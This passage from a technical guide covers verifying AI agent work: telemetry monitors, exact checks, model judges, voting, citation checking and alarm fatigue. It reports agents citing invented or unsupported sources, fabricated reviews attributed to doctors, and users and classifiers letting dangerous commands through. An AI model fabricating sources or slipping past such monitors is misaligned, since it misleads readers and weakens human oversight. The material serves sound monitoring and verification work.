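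### Cheap monitors and exact checks

Telemetry is the record of how a run behaves, such as which tools the agent calls, how long they take and how much its output changes. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) built monitors that learn what telemetry looks like in successful runs and raise an alarm when a new run differs from it. The monitors take less than a millisecond per step and need no examples of failure.

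The monitors and a model judge caught different errors. On one set of runs, a judge based on Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 55% of failures, with a 5% false-alarm rate. It caught all 21 cases where the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those where the agent's context contained corrupted information. The monitor caught all the corrupted-context cases in that set, but across other sets it caught at most 20% of cases where a tool returned the wrong document.

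Like the text classifier, the monitors need recalibration. Dubey calibrated a monitor on one model and moved it to another, where it scored 0.53 and raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on the new model, it scored 0.89.

Exact checks did better than the monitor on the same runs. One check recalculated the agent's stated total from the tool results it had received, and another confirmed that the agent had made every required tool call.

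| Method | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 |
| Recalculated total | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recalculated total and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |

Dubey wrote the checks after inspecting failures in these runs, so the results on these runs are biased in the checks' favor. On 120 later runs with new tasks, the two checks together caught 93% of failures and raised no false alarms on 64 correct runs. The tasks were simple enough that a program could list what a correct run must contain, which isn't true of much agent work.

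When a tool returns a plausible but wrong number, catching the error requires a source outside the run, such as a purchase order, because neither the checks nor the monitors can detect it.

### Where model judges do well

Judges do better when the evidence they need is in front of them. The table shows three cases.

| Task | What the judge could inspect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging answers with wrong or invented legal citations | The answer, with an expert's reference answer and a scoring rubric | Agreed with a team of lawyers in 91% of cases |
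| Finding the first wrong step in a math solution | The complete worked solution | Six comparisons clearly beat rules based on step position |
| Noticing that an agent has drifted from its goal | The agent's output during the run | Caught 21 of 21 cases |

The legal result comes from Manrique and colleagues, the math result from Naagarajan and Streif, and the goal-drift result from Dubey. Naagarajan and Streif audited 30 comparisons, and no method they ran on agent transcripts passed the same test. A math solution contains the whole argument, but an agent's transcript may not show whether a refund reached the customer. The verifiers described earlier that inspect files and databases do better because they can look for that evidence.

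Without a reference answer, a judge has to rely on its own. Kim and colleagues used models as judges by treating each one's answers as correct when grading other models. The judges overrated less accurate models because they accepted any wrong answer that matched their own, and the effect was stronger for models from the same company. They also underrated more accurate models because they marked right answers wrong whenever they had made a mistake.

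For an invoice agent, the judge model should receive the invoice, the ledger entry and the bank's record instead of the agent's account of what it did. The judge should preferably come from a different company than the agent's model. If the figures to be compared are in fixed fields in all three documents, a program can compare them without a judge.

### Voting among repeated runs

Instead of asking a judge, a company can run the same task several times and use the most common answer. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, calculate that voting among five agents with a 5% error rate reduces errors to 0.11%. If *p* is each agent's error rate and *n* is an odd number of agents, the chance that a majority is wrong is the sum of

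C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* agents are wrong. Patel and colleagues, who work for a vendor of agent software, state openly that this formula assumes independent errors. They justify the assumption by varying the random seeds and the models.

A different random seed doesn't make a smudged digit easier to read. Suppose each agent still errs 5% of the time, but all the agents share 60% of those errors. The vote is then wrong on about 3% of items, roughly 26 times the rate if their errors were independent. Raising the number of agents from five to thirteen doesn't help, because all thirteen share the same errors.

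Voting can do worse than one good model. In the Colombian law test, a majority vote among the 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions. The average model scored roughly 75%, and the best scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so on about 14% of them a model had the right answer but the vote did not select it.

Disagreement between models is more useful for exposing errors than the winning answer. Flagging every question on which the 15 models disagreed would have left silent errors in at most 5 of the 305 questions, but a person would have had to review at least two thirds of the questions. Using two or three models would require fewer reviews but miss more errors.

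Five runs use about five times as much computation as one, although running them at the same time limits the delay. Patel and colleagues report that using small, cheap models more than offset the cost of repetition. A company can also save money by requesting a third reading only when the first two differ. If each reading is wrong 5% of the time and errors are independent, the first two differ on about 10% of invoices, so each invoice needs an average of 2.1 readings instead of five.

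Voting should take place before the agent acts. If five runs each made the payment, they would pay the supplier five times, so each run should only propose an amount and an account. The harness should then compare the proposals and make one payment. Amounts and account numbers are easy to compare exactly. For written reports, a program or another model has to decide which versions mean the same thing, and it can get that wrong.

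Rerunning a task after an alarm doesn't always fix the error. Dubey took 55 failed runs back to an earlier step and let the agent continue from there. A plain retry recovered 16% of them. Telling the agent which check had failed, without giving it the correct value, recovered 45%. A separate grader that the agent couldn't see confirmed the recoveries, so the agent hadn't just found an answer that passed the check. Even with this feedback, more than half of the runs were still wrong and needed a person or another source.

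### When the sources disagree

A disagreement shows that at least one source is wrong, but not which one. Knight and Leveson describe two systems that respond to a disagreement without identifying which program is wrong. On the Airbus A310, two programs control the wing flaps and slats, and if their outputs differ by too much for too long, the system disconnects and the crew relies on backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, the signals turn red if two programs give different results.

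The harness for an invoice agent should likewise hold the payment and show a person both values and their sources, such as "agent's reading $1,540, supplier's statement $1,450," with a link to the scan. It shouldn't average the values, because the average, $1,495, is almost certainly wrong. It also shouldn't let the agent choose, since the agent may favor its own reading.

Some disagreements have a predictable cause. A supplier's statement may leave out an invoice from the last day of the month, or show a credit that the company hasn't received yet. The company can write rules for these cases, such as waiting for the next statement before flagging an invoice less than three days old. It can also decide beforehand which source to trust for each field. For example, it should rely on the bank's list to check whether a transfer went through, and on the signed purchase order to check the agreed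 price.

If the company wants a third source to break a tie, it should choose one that shares as few errors as possible with the other two. When two models disagree about a smudged total, a third model reading the same scan may repeat one of their mistakes. Asking the supplier for a clean copy takes longer but avoids the smudge.

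## Linking claims to sources and checking the links

The invoice agent's monthly report attributes higher freight costs to fuel prices, although no invoice mentions fuel. A second model could easily miss the error because it might also rate the explanation as plausible. The claim is easier to check if it has a provenance link, a pointer to the exact passage, record or computation it is based on. A reader can then follow the link and see whether the source mentions fuel.

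### What a link should contain

A link to a whole document is often too vague. If the agent cites a 90-page shipping contract for a surcharge, the reader has to search the whole contract. A checkable link identifies the document and the exact passage, or the database record. For a computed figure, it also includes the code and the inputs. The table shows links for four hypothetical claims.

| Claim in the monthly report | What the link contains |
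|---|---|
| The carrier added a 4% surcharge in March | The contract amendment, the sentence about the surcharge and the version date |
| Invoice 2088 is for $1,450 | The scan, the line with the total and the date the invoice arrived |
| Freight costs rose 12% | The query that selected the freight entries, the date of the ledger copy, the two totals and the formula |
| Fuel prices caused the increase | Nothing, so the agent should remove the claim or label it a guess |

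Each link to a source needs a version or date because sources change. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods*, reviewers judged web pages as they stood at the time of review. If a page had changed since ChatGPT cited it, a good citation could look bad, or the reverse. Saving the text the agent retrieved avoids this problem.

An agent can produce correct work and still cite the wrong sources. In the FinBalance accounting benchmark, Tumpati and colleagues found that one model cited the wrong documents for 52% of the entries in which it had the right accounts and amounts.

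### Citation precision and recall

Suppose the monthly report makes ten claims that need a source, and eight of them have one link each.

| What the link does | Claims |
|---|---|
| Fully supports the claim | 5 |
| Supports part of the claim | 1 |
| Leads to a real document that doesn't support the claim | 1 |
| Leads to a document that doesn't exist | 1 |
| No link | 2 |

Citation precision, the share of links that support their claims, is 5 out of 8, or 63%. Citation recall, the share of claims needing a source that have a supporting link, is 5 out of 10, or 50%. Counting partial support raises precision to 75% and recall to 60%.

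An agent can improve precision or recall without making the report more reliable. Deleting the three faulty links raises precision to 100%, but half the claims still have no support. Attaching every document to every claim could raise recall, but most of the links would be irrelevant.

Some studies replace recall with another measure. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) calls precision "citation accuracy" and pairs it with "citation thoroughness", the share of all possible correct citations that an answer includes. In the paper's example, four of an answer's seven citations are correct and ten correct citations were possible, so accuracy is 4/7 and thoroughness is 4/10. If three sources support the same claim, an answer that cites only one of them scores lower on thoroughness, although one good source may be enough for the reader. Recall is more useful for finding unsupported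 claims.

### Recording links while the agent works

An agent can cite sources as it writes, or write first and look for sources afterwards. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared the two methods on four datasets. Citing during writing favored precision but covered fewer claims and was slower. Adding or checking citations afterwards covered more claims and remained competitive in correctness. With both methods, citation quality depended mainly on how well the system retrieved sources.

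If an agent searches for a source after writing a claim, it can find one that agrees with the claim but wasn't used to produce it. For the fuel claim, the agent might find a real news article about rising fuel prices that is on topic but doesn't show why this company's freight bill went up. A link recorded during the work is more useful for tracing an error because it shows what the agent had read. If the agent adds links later, the harness can label them as added afterward.

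The harness can create most links itself. It gives each tool result an identifier and saves the text. A program then rejects any citation that doesn't use one of these identifiers, so the agent can't cite an invented document, though it can still cite the wrong document for a claim.

Links can also get lost when several agents share the work. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues studied three deep research systems, which search the web and write long reports with citations (*Who is the Agent to Blame?*, 2026). In these systems, a searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Hirsch and colleagues sampled sentences from each agent and compared them with the material that agent had received. They counted unsupported statements and missing or incomplete citations as mistakes.

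Searchers that summarized one document at a time made mistakes in 1–15% of sentences, while one that summarized several documents together made mistakes in 62%. In Nvidia's AI-Q, about 85% of the errors in final reports started with the orchestrator, and about 70% of the orchestrator's errors involved citations rather than invented content. MS-Agent sometimes cited the identifiers of its own internal notes instead of the original sources.

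Hirsch and colleagues then tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. In one, they gave the orchestrator excerpts from the sources instead of the researcher's notes. In the other, they told it not to use uncited information.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6% | 64.5% |
| Source excerpts instead of notes | 94.1% | 69.7% |
| Instruction against uncited information | 91.0% | 69.6% |

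Report quality barely changed. The standard errors are 2 to 4 percentage points, so chance could explain part of the improvement. Still, both changes are easy to make, and passing on excerpts also gives a checker the exact text to compare with the claim.

### Checking the links step by step

An automated check starts by splitting the report into single claims. "Freight costs rose 12% because of fuel prices" contains two claims, and the ledger supports only the first. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to split medical answers this way for their checking system, SourceCheckup. A doctor reviewed 330 of the resulting statements and found all of them in the original answers, but GPT-4 had left out another six. An omitted claim is a silent error in the check itself, because no later step examines it.

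The check also has to match links to claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) uses a program that applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. This method needs no language model, but it can assign a source to a sentence the writer never meant it to support.

The next step is to test whether the source exists. For an invoice, a program looks up the document number. For web pages, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, released a tool called urlhealth, which requests the address and returns one of four results:

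- Live: the page loads.
- Dead: the page is missing, but the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, has an old copy.
- Likely invented: the page is missing and the archive has no copy.
- Unknown: the website returned some other error or didn't respond.

Many websites block automated requests, so treating "unknown" as "missing" would cause false alarms. Rao and colleagues opened 600 unknown links in a real browser and found that 89% were live or merely blocked. The tool can also mistake a real page for an invented one if the archive never saved it.

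Rao and colleagues let three models use the tool to correct their own links on 435 questions. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures exclude the 10–20% of links with an unknown result. Rao and colleagues also report that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links were likely invented, which doesn't fit with only 0.6% being broken, but the improvement is large either way. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged. An agent can also replace a broken link with any page that loads, so the later steps have to run again after each correction.

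An agent can cite a real source that it never opened. The harness can catch this by comparing each link with the log of retrieved documents. Hirsch and colleagues used the log to discard links that a system had never retrieved. They also took the source text from the log instead of downloading it again, which avoids problems with paywalls and changed pages. Comparing links with the log can't show that the agent used the right part of a document, or that it used the document at all.

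If the link includes a quotation, a program can search for it in the saved text. *Application of large language models to the annotation of cell lines* describes a strict and a looser version of this test. The strict version ignores only differences in capitalization and spacing, so a changed dash can make a real quotation fail. The looser version keeps only letters and digits, which prevents such false alarms but would be risky for invoices, because "$14.50" and "$1,450" both become "1450". A safer version also keeps the decimal points in numbers.

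A quotation can be exact and still not support the claim, so the next step is to judge support. The testicular cancer study used three levels. A source fully supports a claim if it directly backs the statement, and partially supports it if it covers only the broader topic or some of the claims attached to that source. Otherwise, the claim is unsupported. For example, a document that says only that costs rose would partially support "freight costs rose 12%".

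A program can help with this judgment. *An Evidence-Grounded Research Assistant for Functional Genomics and Drug Target Assessment* describes a research agent that uses a program to look for gene and database identifiers that don't appear in the evidence, and a language model to judge whether the evidence supports each statement. If either check finds a problem, the statement can't count as fully supported. Together, the checks catch more errors than either would alone, but they also raise more false alarms. For the monthly report, a program could confirm that every amount and invoice number in a claim appears in the linked text.

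The last step is to find claims that need a source but don't have one. Hirsch and colleagues had a model decide whether each sentence needed a citation. The usual risk is that a factual claim is mistaken for an opinion or a general remark. A company can reduce this risk with a simple rule, such as requiring a link for every amount, date, name and cause. A program that looks only for numbers would still miss "Freight costs were unusually high."

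### How reliable the automatic judges are

Judging whether a source supports a claim is the hardest step to automate. Wu and colleagues asked three doctors to judge 284 pairs of medical statements and sources, and GPT-4 agreed with the majority on 88%. A majority vote filters out some individual mistakes, so it is fairer to compare GPT-4's average agreement with a single doctor to the doctors' agreement with each other. Both were about 85%, so GPT-4 did roughly as well as another doctor would have.

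In a separate test, doctors reviewed 110 statements from a version of GPT-4 with web search, all of which the judge had flagged as unsupported. The doctors agreed on 105, an alarm precision of about 95%. Because the test covered only flagged statements, it doesn't show how many unsupported statements the judge missed.

Other studies provide weaker evidence for their judges.

| Study | Human comparison | Agreement |
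|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 284 statement–source pairs | 88% with the majority of three doctors |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | 100 statement–source pairs | Correlation of 0.62 |
| Hirsch and colleagues | 50 sentences | 76% received the same label |
| Onweller and colleagues | 50–100 judgments | Not reported |

The tasks differ, so these figures can't be used to rank the judges. Hirsch and colleagues' judge had to detect errors and identify their type, and their human annotators didn't always agree either.

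If three of a report's 50 claims were unsupported and the judge was wrong 12% of the time on both sound and unsupported claims, only about 32% of the claims it flagged would be unsupported. A person should therefore check the flagged claims before the agent deletes or rewrites them.

### How often research agents cite badly

Most bad citations lead to real pages that don't support the claim. The table separates three kinds of failure.

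| Failure | Rate | Study |
|---|---|---|
| The address was probably invented | 3–13% of links | Rao and colleagues, 10 models and agents |
| The page once existed but is now dead | 0–7% of links | Rao and colleagues, same models |
| The cited page doesn't support the claim | 23–61% of cited claims | Onweller and colleagues, 11 leading commercial models |

Links fail for different reasons in different systems. For OpenAI's deep research agent, 3.5% of links were probably invented and 6.6% were dead. For Google's agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 13.3% were probably invented and 5.2% were dead. Accepting only links to pages the agent has opened would address the invented links, and saving copies of pages or using a more recent search index would address the dead ones.

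Testing only whether links work would miss most citation errors. In Onweller and colleagues' study, 100% of GPT-5.4's links worked, after rounding, and 94% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim in only 48% of cases. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate of supported claims, at 77%.

These support rates may be too low because the program sometimes assigned citations to sentences they weren't meant to cover. The paper reports 130 questions, but every model's success rate is a multiple of one thirtieth, so each model may have answered only about 30.

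Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls an agent could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest that the models struggle to keep facts from many sources apart. That would fit Hirsch and colleagues' finding that agents make fewer mistakes when they summarize one document at a time. Onweller and colleagues report these results as percentages without citation counts, so the figures for the two-call limit may rest on very few citations.

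Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine public systems, including search engines and research agents. The table shows the research agents' results from August 2025.

| Research agent | Citations that support their statement | Relevant statements that no listed source supports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 79% | 13% |
| YouChat | 72% | 75% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62% | 90% |
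| Perplexity | 58% | 98% |
| Gemini | 50% | 54% |

Citation precision isn't enough on its own. Almost three quarters of YouChat's citations were correct, but three quarters of its relevant statements had no support in any source it listed. Some of the paper's figures may be wrong. It gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in one place and 40.3% in another, and lists GPT-5 at exactly 87.5% on three different measures.

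Open-source research agents varied just as widely. Hirsch and colleagues measured citation recall on 20 questions and found 59% for AI-Q, 29% for MS-Agent and 7% for TrajectoryKit. TrajectoryKit uses a smaller model, which often invented statistics and cited sources that didn't contain them.

Medical answers have the same problem. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, ran SourceCheckup on 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. About 30% of the statements made by GPT-4o with web search had no support, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement.

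How well sources support an answer also depends on the kind of question. In the 2024 version of the study, GPT-4 with web search gave fully supported answers to nearly 80% of questions based on Mayo Clinic pages but only about 30% of those based on Reddit posts. The Reddit questions were more open-ended and often needed several sources. A question about why freight costs rose is more like the Reddit questions than a request to look up one invoice is.

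### What checking a report costs

The cost of checking depends mostly on how many claim-source pairs the judge compares. In the DeepTRACE study, an average YouChat research report had about 53 statements, 57 sources and 42 citations. Checking only the citations takes 42 judgments, while comparing every statement with every source takes about 3,000. If each judgment uses 5,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $1, the citation check costs about 20 cents and the full comparison about $15. The full comparison can find support that the agent didn't cite, so a company could reserve it for claims that fail the citation check.

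Checking by hand costs much more. Hirsch and colleagues' annotators took about 10 minutes per sentence and earned $35 an hour. At that rate, checking 53 statements would take one person almost nine hours and cost about $310. The annotators had to search through everything an agent had received, so links to exact passages should make the work faster. A company can also limit manual checks to the flagged claims and a small random sample of the others. The sample gives a rough idea of what the judge misses.

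### Invented references in professional work

Rao and colleagues describe *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which a court sanctioned a New York attorney for submitting a brief with case citations that ChatGPT had made up. Reviewers for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, found AI-generated references in a paper with authors from Tsinghua University, which led to the paper's withdrawal. Rao and colleagues also report that Perplexity, an AI search engine, fabricated reviews and attributed them to named doctors.

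In the ICLR case, reviewers noticed the problem when they received the finished paper, but its authors could have looked up each reference before submission. A tool like urlhealth only works on web addresses, but a program can search a library catalog or legal database for a title and compare the authors and date. When a reference only partly matches, a person should check it, because it could be a real work with a typo or an invented one with a familiar title.

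### What a supported claim can still get wrong

A source can support a claim and still be wrong. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a health source: whether it exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose. The automated steps above check only the first two.

*Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine* shows how often the third question matters. It examined 3,081 links in Microsoft Copilot's answers about dietary supplements and classified 73% as unverified sources, such as blogs and shopping pages. The study sorted links mainly by type of website, so it doesn't show how many pages were wrong. A company can extend its rules about which source to trust for each invoice field to the claims in a report.

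Several links can also lead back to one source, in which case they share its errors. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traced claims about irrigation from document to document. It recorded whether each document produced its own data, cited another work or gave no source, with a separate category for cited works that didn't contain the claim. A checker that stops at the first link would accept a document that only repeats such a statistic. For important figures, the checker should follow the links back to the original data.

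Onweller and colleagues warn that working links to relevant pages may also give readers a false sense of trust. A company can log how often readers open the links in its own reports. If readers rarely open them, the company can print the supporting passage beside each important claim, so that a manager can compare the two without opening anything. The fuel claim would have "no supporting passage found" printed beside it.

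## Keeping false alarms low enough that people respond

An alarm helps only if someone acts on it, and people seem to act less reliably when most alarms are false. A manager who has seen "no supporting passage found" beside ten correct claims may ignore it beside an eleventh that is wrong. Even an accurate check can raise mostly false alarms, because correct items usually far outnumber errors.

### Why rare errors make good checks noisy

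The formula for alarm precision comes from counting alarms. Among *N* items, a check raises *pdN* real alarms and (1 − *p*)*fN* false ones, where *p* is the error rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of both, and *N* cancels. Dividing real alarms by false ones shows what precision depends on:

real alarms / false alarms = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *d*/*f*

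In the invoice example, *p*/(1 − *p*) is 30/970, or about 1 to 32, so the detection rate has to be about 32 times the false-alarm rate for half of the alarms to be real. The table shows the results for a check that catches 90% of the errors.

| False-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27 | 49 | 36% |
| 2% | 27 | 19 | 58% |
| 0.5% | 27 | 5 | 85% |
| 0.3% | 27 | 3 | 90% |

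Catching more errors barely helps. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, perfect detection would raise precision only from 36% to 38%.

Precision also falls when the agent improves. If a better model makes 3 errors in 1,000 invoices instead of 30, the precision of the check with a 0.5% false-alarm rate drops from 85% to 35%. Adding checks has a similar effect. Ten checks that each flag 0.5% of correct invoices will together flag almost 5% of them if their false alarms are independent. Some checks have far higher false-alarm rates than any in the table, such as the models that flagged nearly every clean set of company accounts.

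### What people do when most alarms are false

Hospitals have studied this problem for decades. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every monitor alarm in five intensive care units over 31 days. The monitors of 461 patients raised more than 2.5 million alarms, and audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day. Nurse researchers examined 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and found that 89% were false.

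For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours to measure how quickly they responded to alarms. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 87% in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward required no action. The table shows how long nurses took to respond to potentially critical alarms when no clinician was in the room.

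| Alarms for the same patient in the past two hours that required no action | Intensive care, median | Ward, median | Ward, time to answer 75% of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

In intensive care, the median response took ten times as long after the most alarms as after the fewest. On the ward, the median did not rise steadily, but the slow responses became much slower. The study was observational and didn't adjust for workload, so nurses with more alarms may have responded more slowly because they were busier. Bonafide and colleagues also cite laboratory experiments in which people exposed to many false alarms quickly learned to ignore them or respond more slowly, which makes alarm fatigue a more plausible explanation.

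More alarms may slow responses only slightly in some settings. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) observed 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments. Staff confirmed high-severity alarms in a median of 11 seconds and low-severity ones in 132 seconds. An additional 128 alarms an hour slowed the response to high-severity alarms by one second. Confirming an alarm may take less effort than visiting the patient, so these times aren't comparable with those from the children's hospital.

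Doctors override most automated warnings about prescriptions, though often for good reason, so an override rate alone can't show whether people are ignoring real alarms. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), Poly, Islam and colleagues reviewed 23 observational studies, in which doctors overrode 46–96% of warnings. Reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, for instance because the patient had already tolerated the drug. In the study with the 29% figure, which covered doses that depend on kidney function, doctors overrode 78% of warnings, so they wrongly dismissed more than half of all warnings.

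### Missing what is rare

People also miss more errors when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) tested this in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* by having people look for tools among other objects. Mammogram specialists missed more cancers in ordinary clinical work than when the same cases appeared among many other cancers, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes observational data from a game where players look for illegal items.

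| Task | Missed when rare | Missed when more common |
|---|---|---|
| Finding tools | 30% (present in 1% of trials) | 7% (present in 50%) |
| Finding cancers in mammograms | 30% (clinical work) | 12% (many cancers among the cases) |
| Finding illegal items in a game | 73% (under 0.15% of the time) | 8% (over 1% of the time) |

In the game, the rarest items may also have been the hardest to recognize. In another laboratory study, participants who could correct their last answer caught their mistakes, which suggests that some misses come from answering too quickly. A review screen could therefore let people reopen the last item.

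Comparing an invoice with a ledger entry isn't quite the same as searching a picture, so the effect may be larger or smaller. But the effect is another reason for a company to aim for high precision. Someone who reads all 1,000 invoices will find an error in 3% of them, while someone who reads only the invoices flagged by a check with 85% precision will find an error in most of them.

### Permission prompts

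Many coding agents ask the user to approve a command before running it. An agent that asks about every command is like a check that flags everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Nearly all of those commands may be safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, the researchers changed the text of one prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

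Anthropic sells the product and used these results to justify replacing most prompts with the classifier. The testers may also have been less careful in a test environment than with their own files. The decline during a session is weaker evidence than the overall figure, because Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous command was random.

Some people turn off approval prompts altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. However, when the agent proposes a plan, users reject it 39% of the time. Plans may deserve rejection more often than single commands do, but one question about a whole payment run is likely to get more attention than 50 questions about its steps.

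### Limits for code-checking tools

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes how Google learned, through several failed attempts, how much noise its developers would accept from tools that look for faults in code without running it. Google first listed the tools' warnings on a dashboard, which few developers used. In 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 warnings. Of these, 44% led to bug reports but only 16% to fixes. Google then posted warnings in code reviews, but false alarms made developers lose confidence in the tool.

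Google later set a limit on false alarms based on how developers respond to warnings. It counts a warning as an "effective false positive" if the developer takes no positive action after seeing it, even if the warning is correct. Google allows up to 10% of a check's warnings to be effective false positives in code review, but none if the check stops code from compiling. The 10% limit is a share of warnings, so it corresponds to a precision of 90%. The invoice check in the first table would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.3% to meet it. Google chose the limit from experience, and no experiment shows that 10% works better than 5% or 20%.

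OpenAI similarly accepted a modestly lower detection rate from its AI code reviewer in return for fewer false alarms, because developers bypass a noisy tool (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*). Developers at OpenAI change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, so nearly half of the comments could be effective false positives by Google's definition. Yet more than 80% of the reactions developers leave on comments are positive, so they may tolerate more noise from a reviewer that also finds serious bugs. Both figures are observational, and people who leave reactions may not be typical.

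Two studies of open-source projects measure whether developers act on AI review comments. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) covers 54,713 comments from three AI tools, and *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) covers more than 22,000. Under this measure, a correct comment counts as a failure if the developer ignores it, and bugs the tool never mentioned aren't counted.

### Blocking, queueing or logging

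The first design choice is how much each alarm should interrupt people. That depends on how much damage the error could do and how hard it would be to undo.

| Response | Suitable errors | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Block the action until a person decides | Costly and hard to reverse | The bank account doesn't match the supplier's record |
| Add the item to a daily queue | Important but easy to correct later | The expense account is unusual for this supplier |
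| Log it | Minor, or found by a new check | The supplier's name has a different spelling |

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that checks only riskier actions. The agent can read files and edit the user's project unchecked, because users can review and undo the edits. Riskier actions, such as shell commands, go to a classifier. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can try another approach, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system escalates to a person. OpenAI reports that a similar system for its Codex agent approves 99.93% of all actions in internal use, stopping about 7 in 10,000.

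Evidence that severity levels reduce alarm fatigue is still limited. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review of hospital warnings, found that only single-site studies had shown tiered alerts to be feasible.

### Merging alarms and attaching evidence

The next step is to merge alarms that have the same cause. If the connection to the bank drops during 40 payments, the harness should raise one alarm that lists all 40 invoices. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two possible causes of fatigue: too much information to process, and repeated exposure to the same warning. Merging alarms could reduce both.

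A lasting condition needs only one alarm. Drew and colleagues recommend that heart monitors signal when atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, starts and ends, rather than throughout. Similarly, a supplier's new bank account should raise one alarm, not one for each invoice. Merging alarms can hide an invoice with a different problem, so the harness should recheck every invoice in the group after someone fixes the shared cause.

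Each alarm should include the evidence and a suggested next action. At the children's hospital, the text messages to nurses' phones contained only a room number and the word "monitor," so nurses couldn't tell from the message how urgent the alarm was. A useful invoice alarm would link to the scan and read "Invoice 2088: ledger $1,540, supplier's statement $1,450. Payment held. Compare with the scan, then correct or confirm."

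Clear wording can prevent people from dismissing a correct alarm. One of Google's checks warned when code passed too many values to a text-formatting function. About once a week, a developer reported the warning as wrong, but the warning was always correct. The developers were using formatting codes that the function didn't support. The reports stopped after Google changed the message to name the one code that worked.

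### Adding a second, costlier check

A check that uses little compute can flag anything suspicious, and one that uses more can then examine only the flagged items. Anthropic's classifier works this way. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking, and its second uses step-by-step reasoning to assess each flagged action.

The second stage reduced the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real actions. But the share of dangerous actions that got through, measured on only 52 examples, rose from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

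The table shows what the same rates would mean for the 1,000 invoices.

| | First check only | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms | 28 | 25 |
| False alarms | 82 | 4 |
| Precision | 25% | 87% |
| Errors with no alarm | 2 | 5 |

The second check would run on only 110 invoices. It would remove 78 false alarms at the cost of three more silent errors.

A second check can lose fewer real alarms if it is independent of the first. *OpenCodeReview* describes an AI code reviewer whose second stage tries to disprove each comment from the first. The second stage receives the code change but not the first stage's exploration of the project. According to the paper, this removes invented problems without lowering the detection rate.

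### Setting the threshold

Most checks, like the text classifier for false successes, can be stricter or looser, and the best setting depends on what a missed error costs compared with a review. Trębacz and colleagues propose a formula for deciding whether to show a finding. Let *q* be the probability that the finding is correct, *S* the cost it would save, *v* the cost of checking it and *F* the additional damage from a false alarm, such as lost trust. Showing the finding is worthwhile if

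*qS* − *v* − (1 − *q*)*F* > 0

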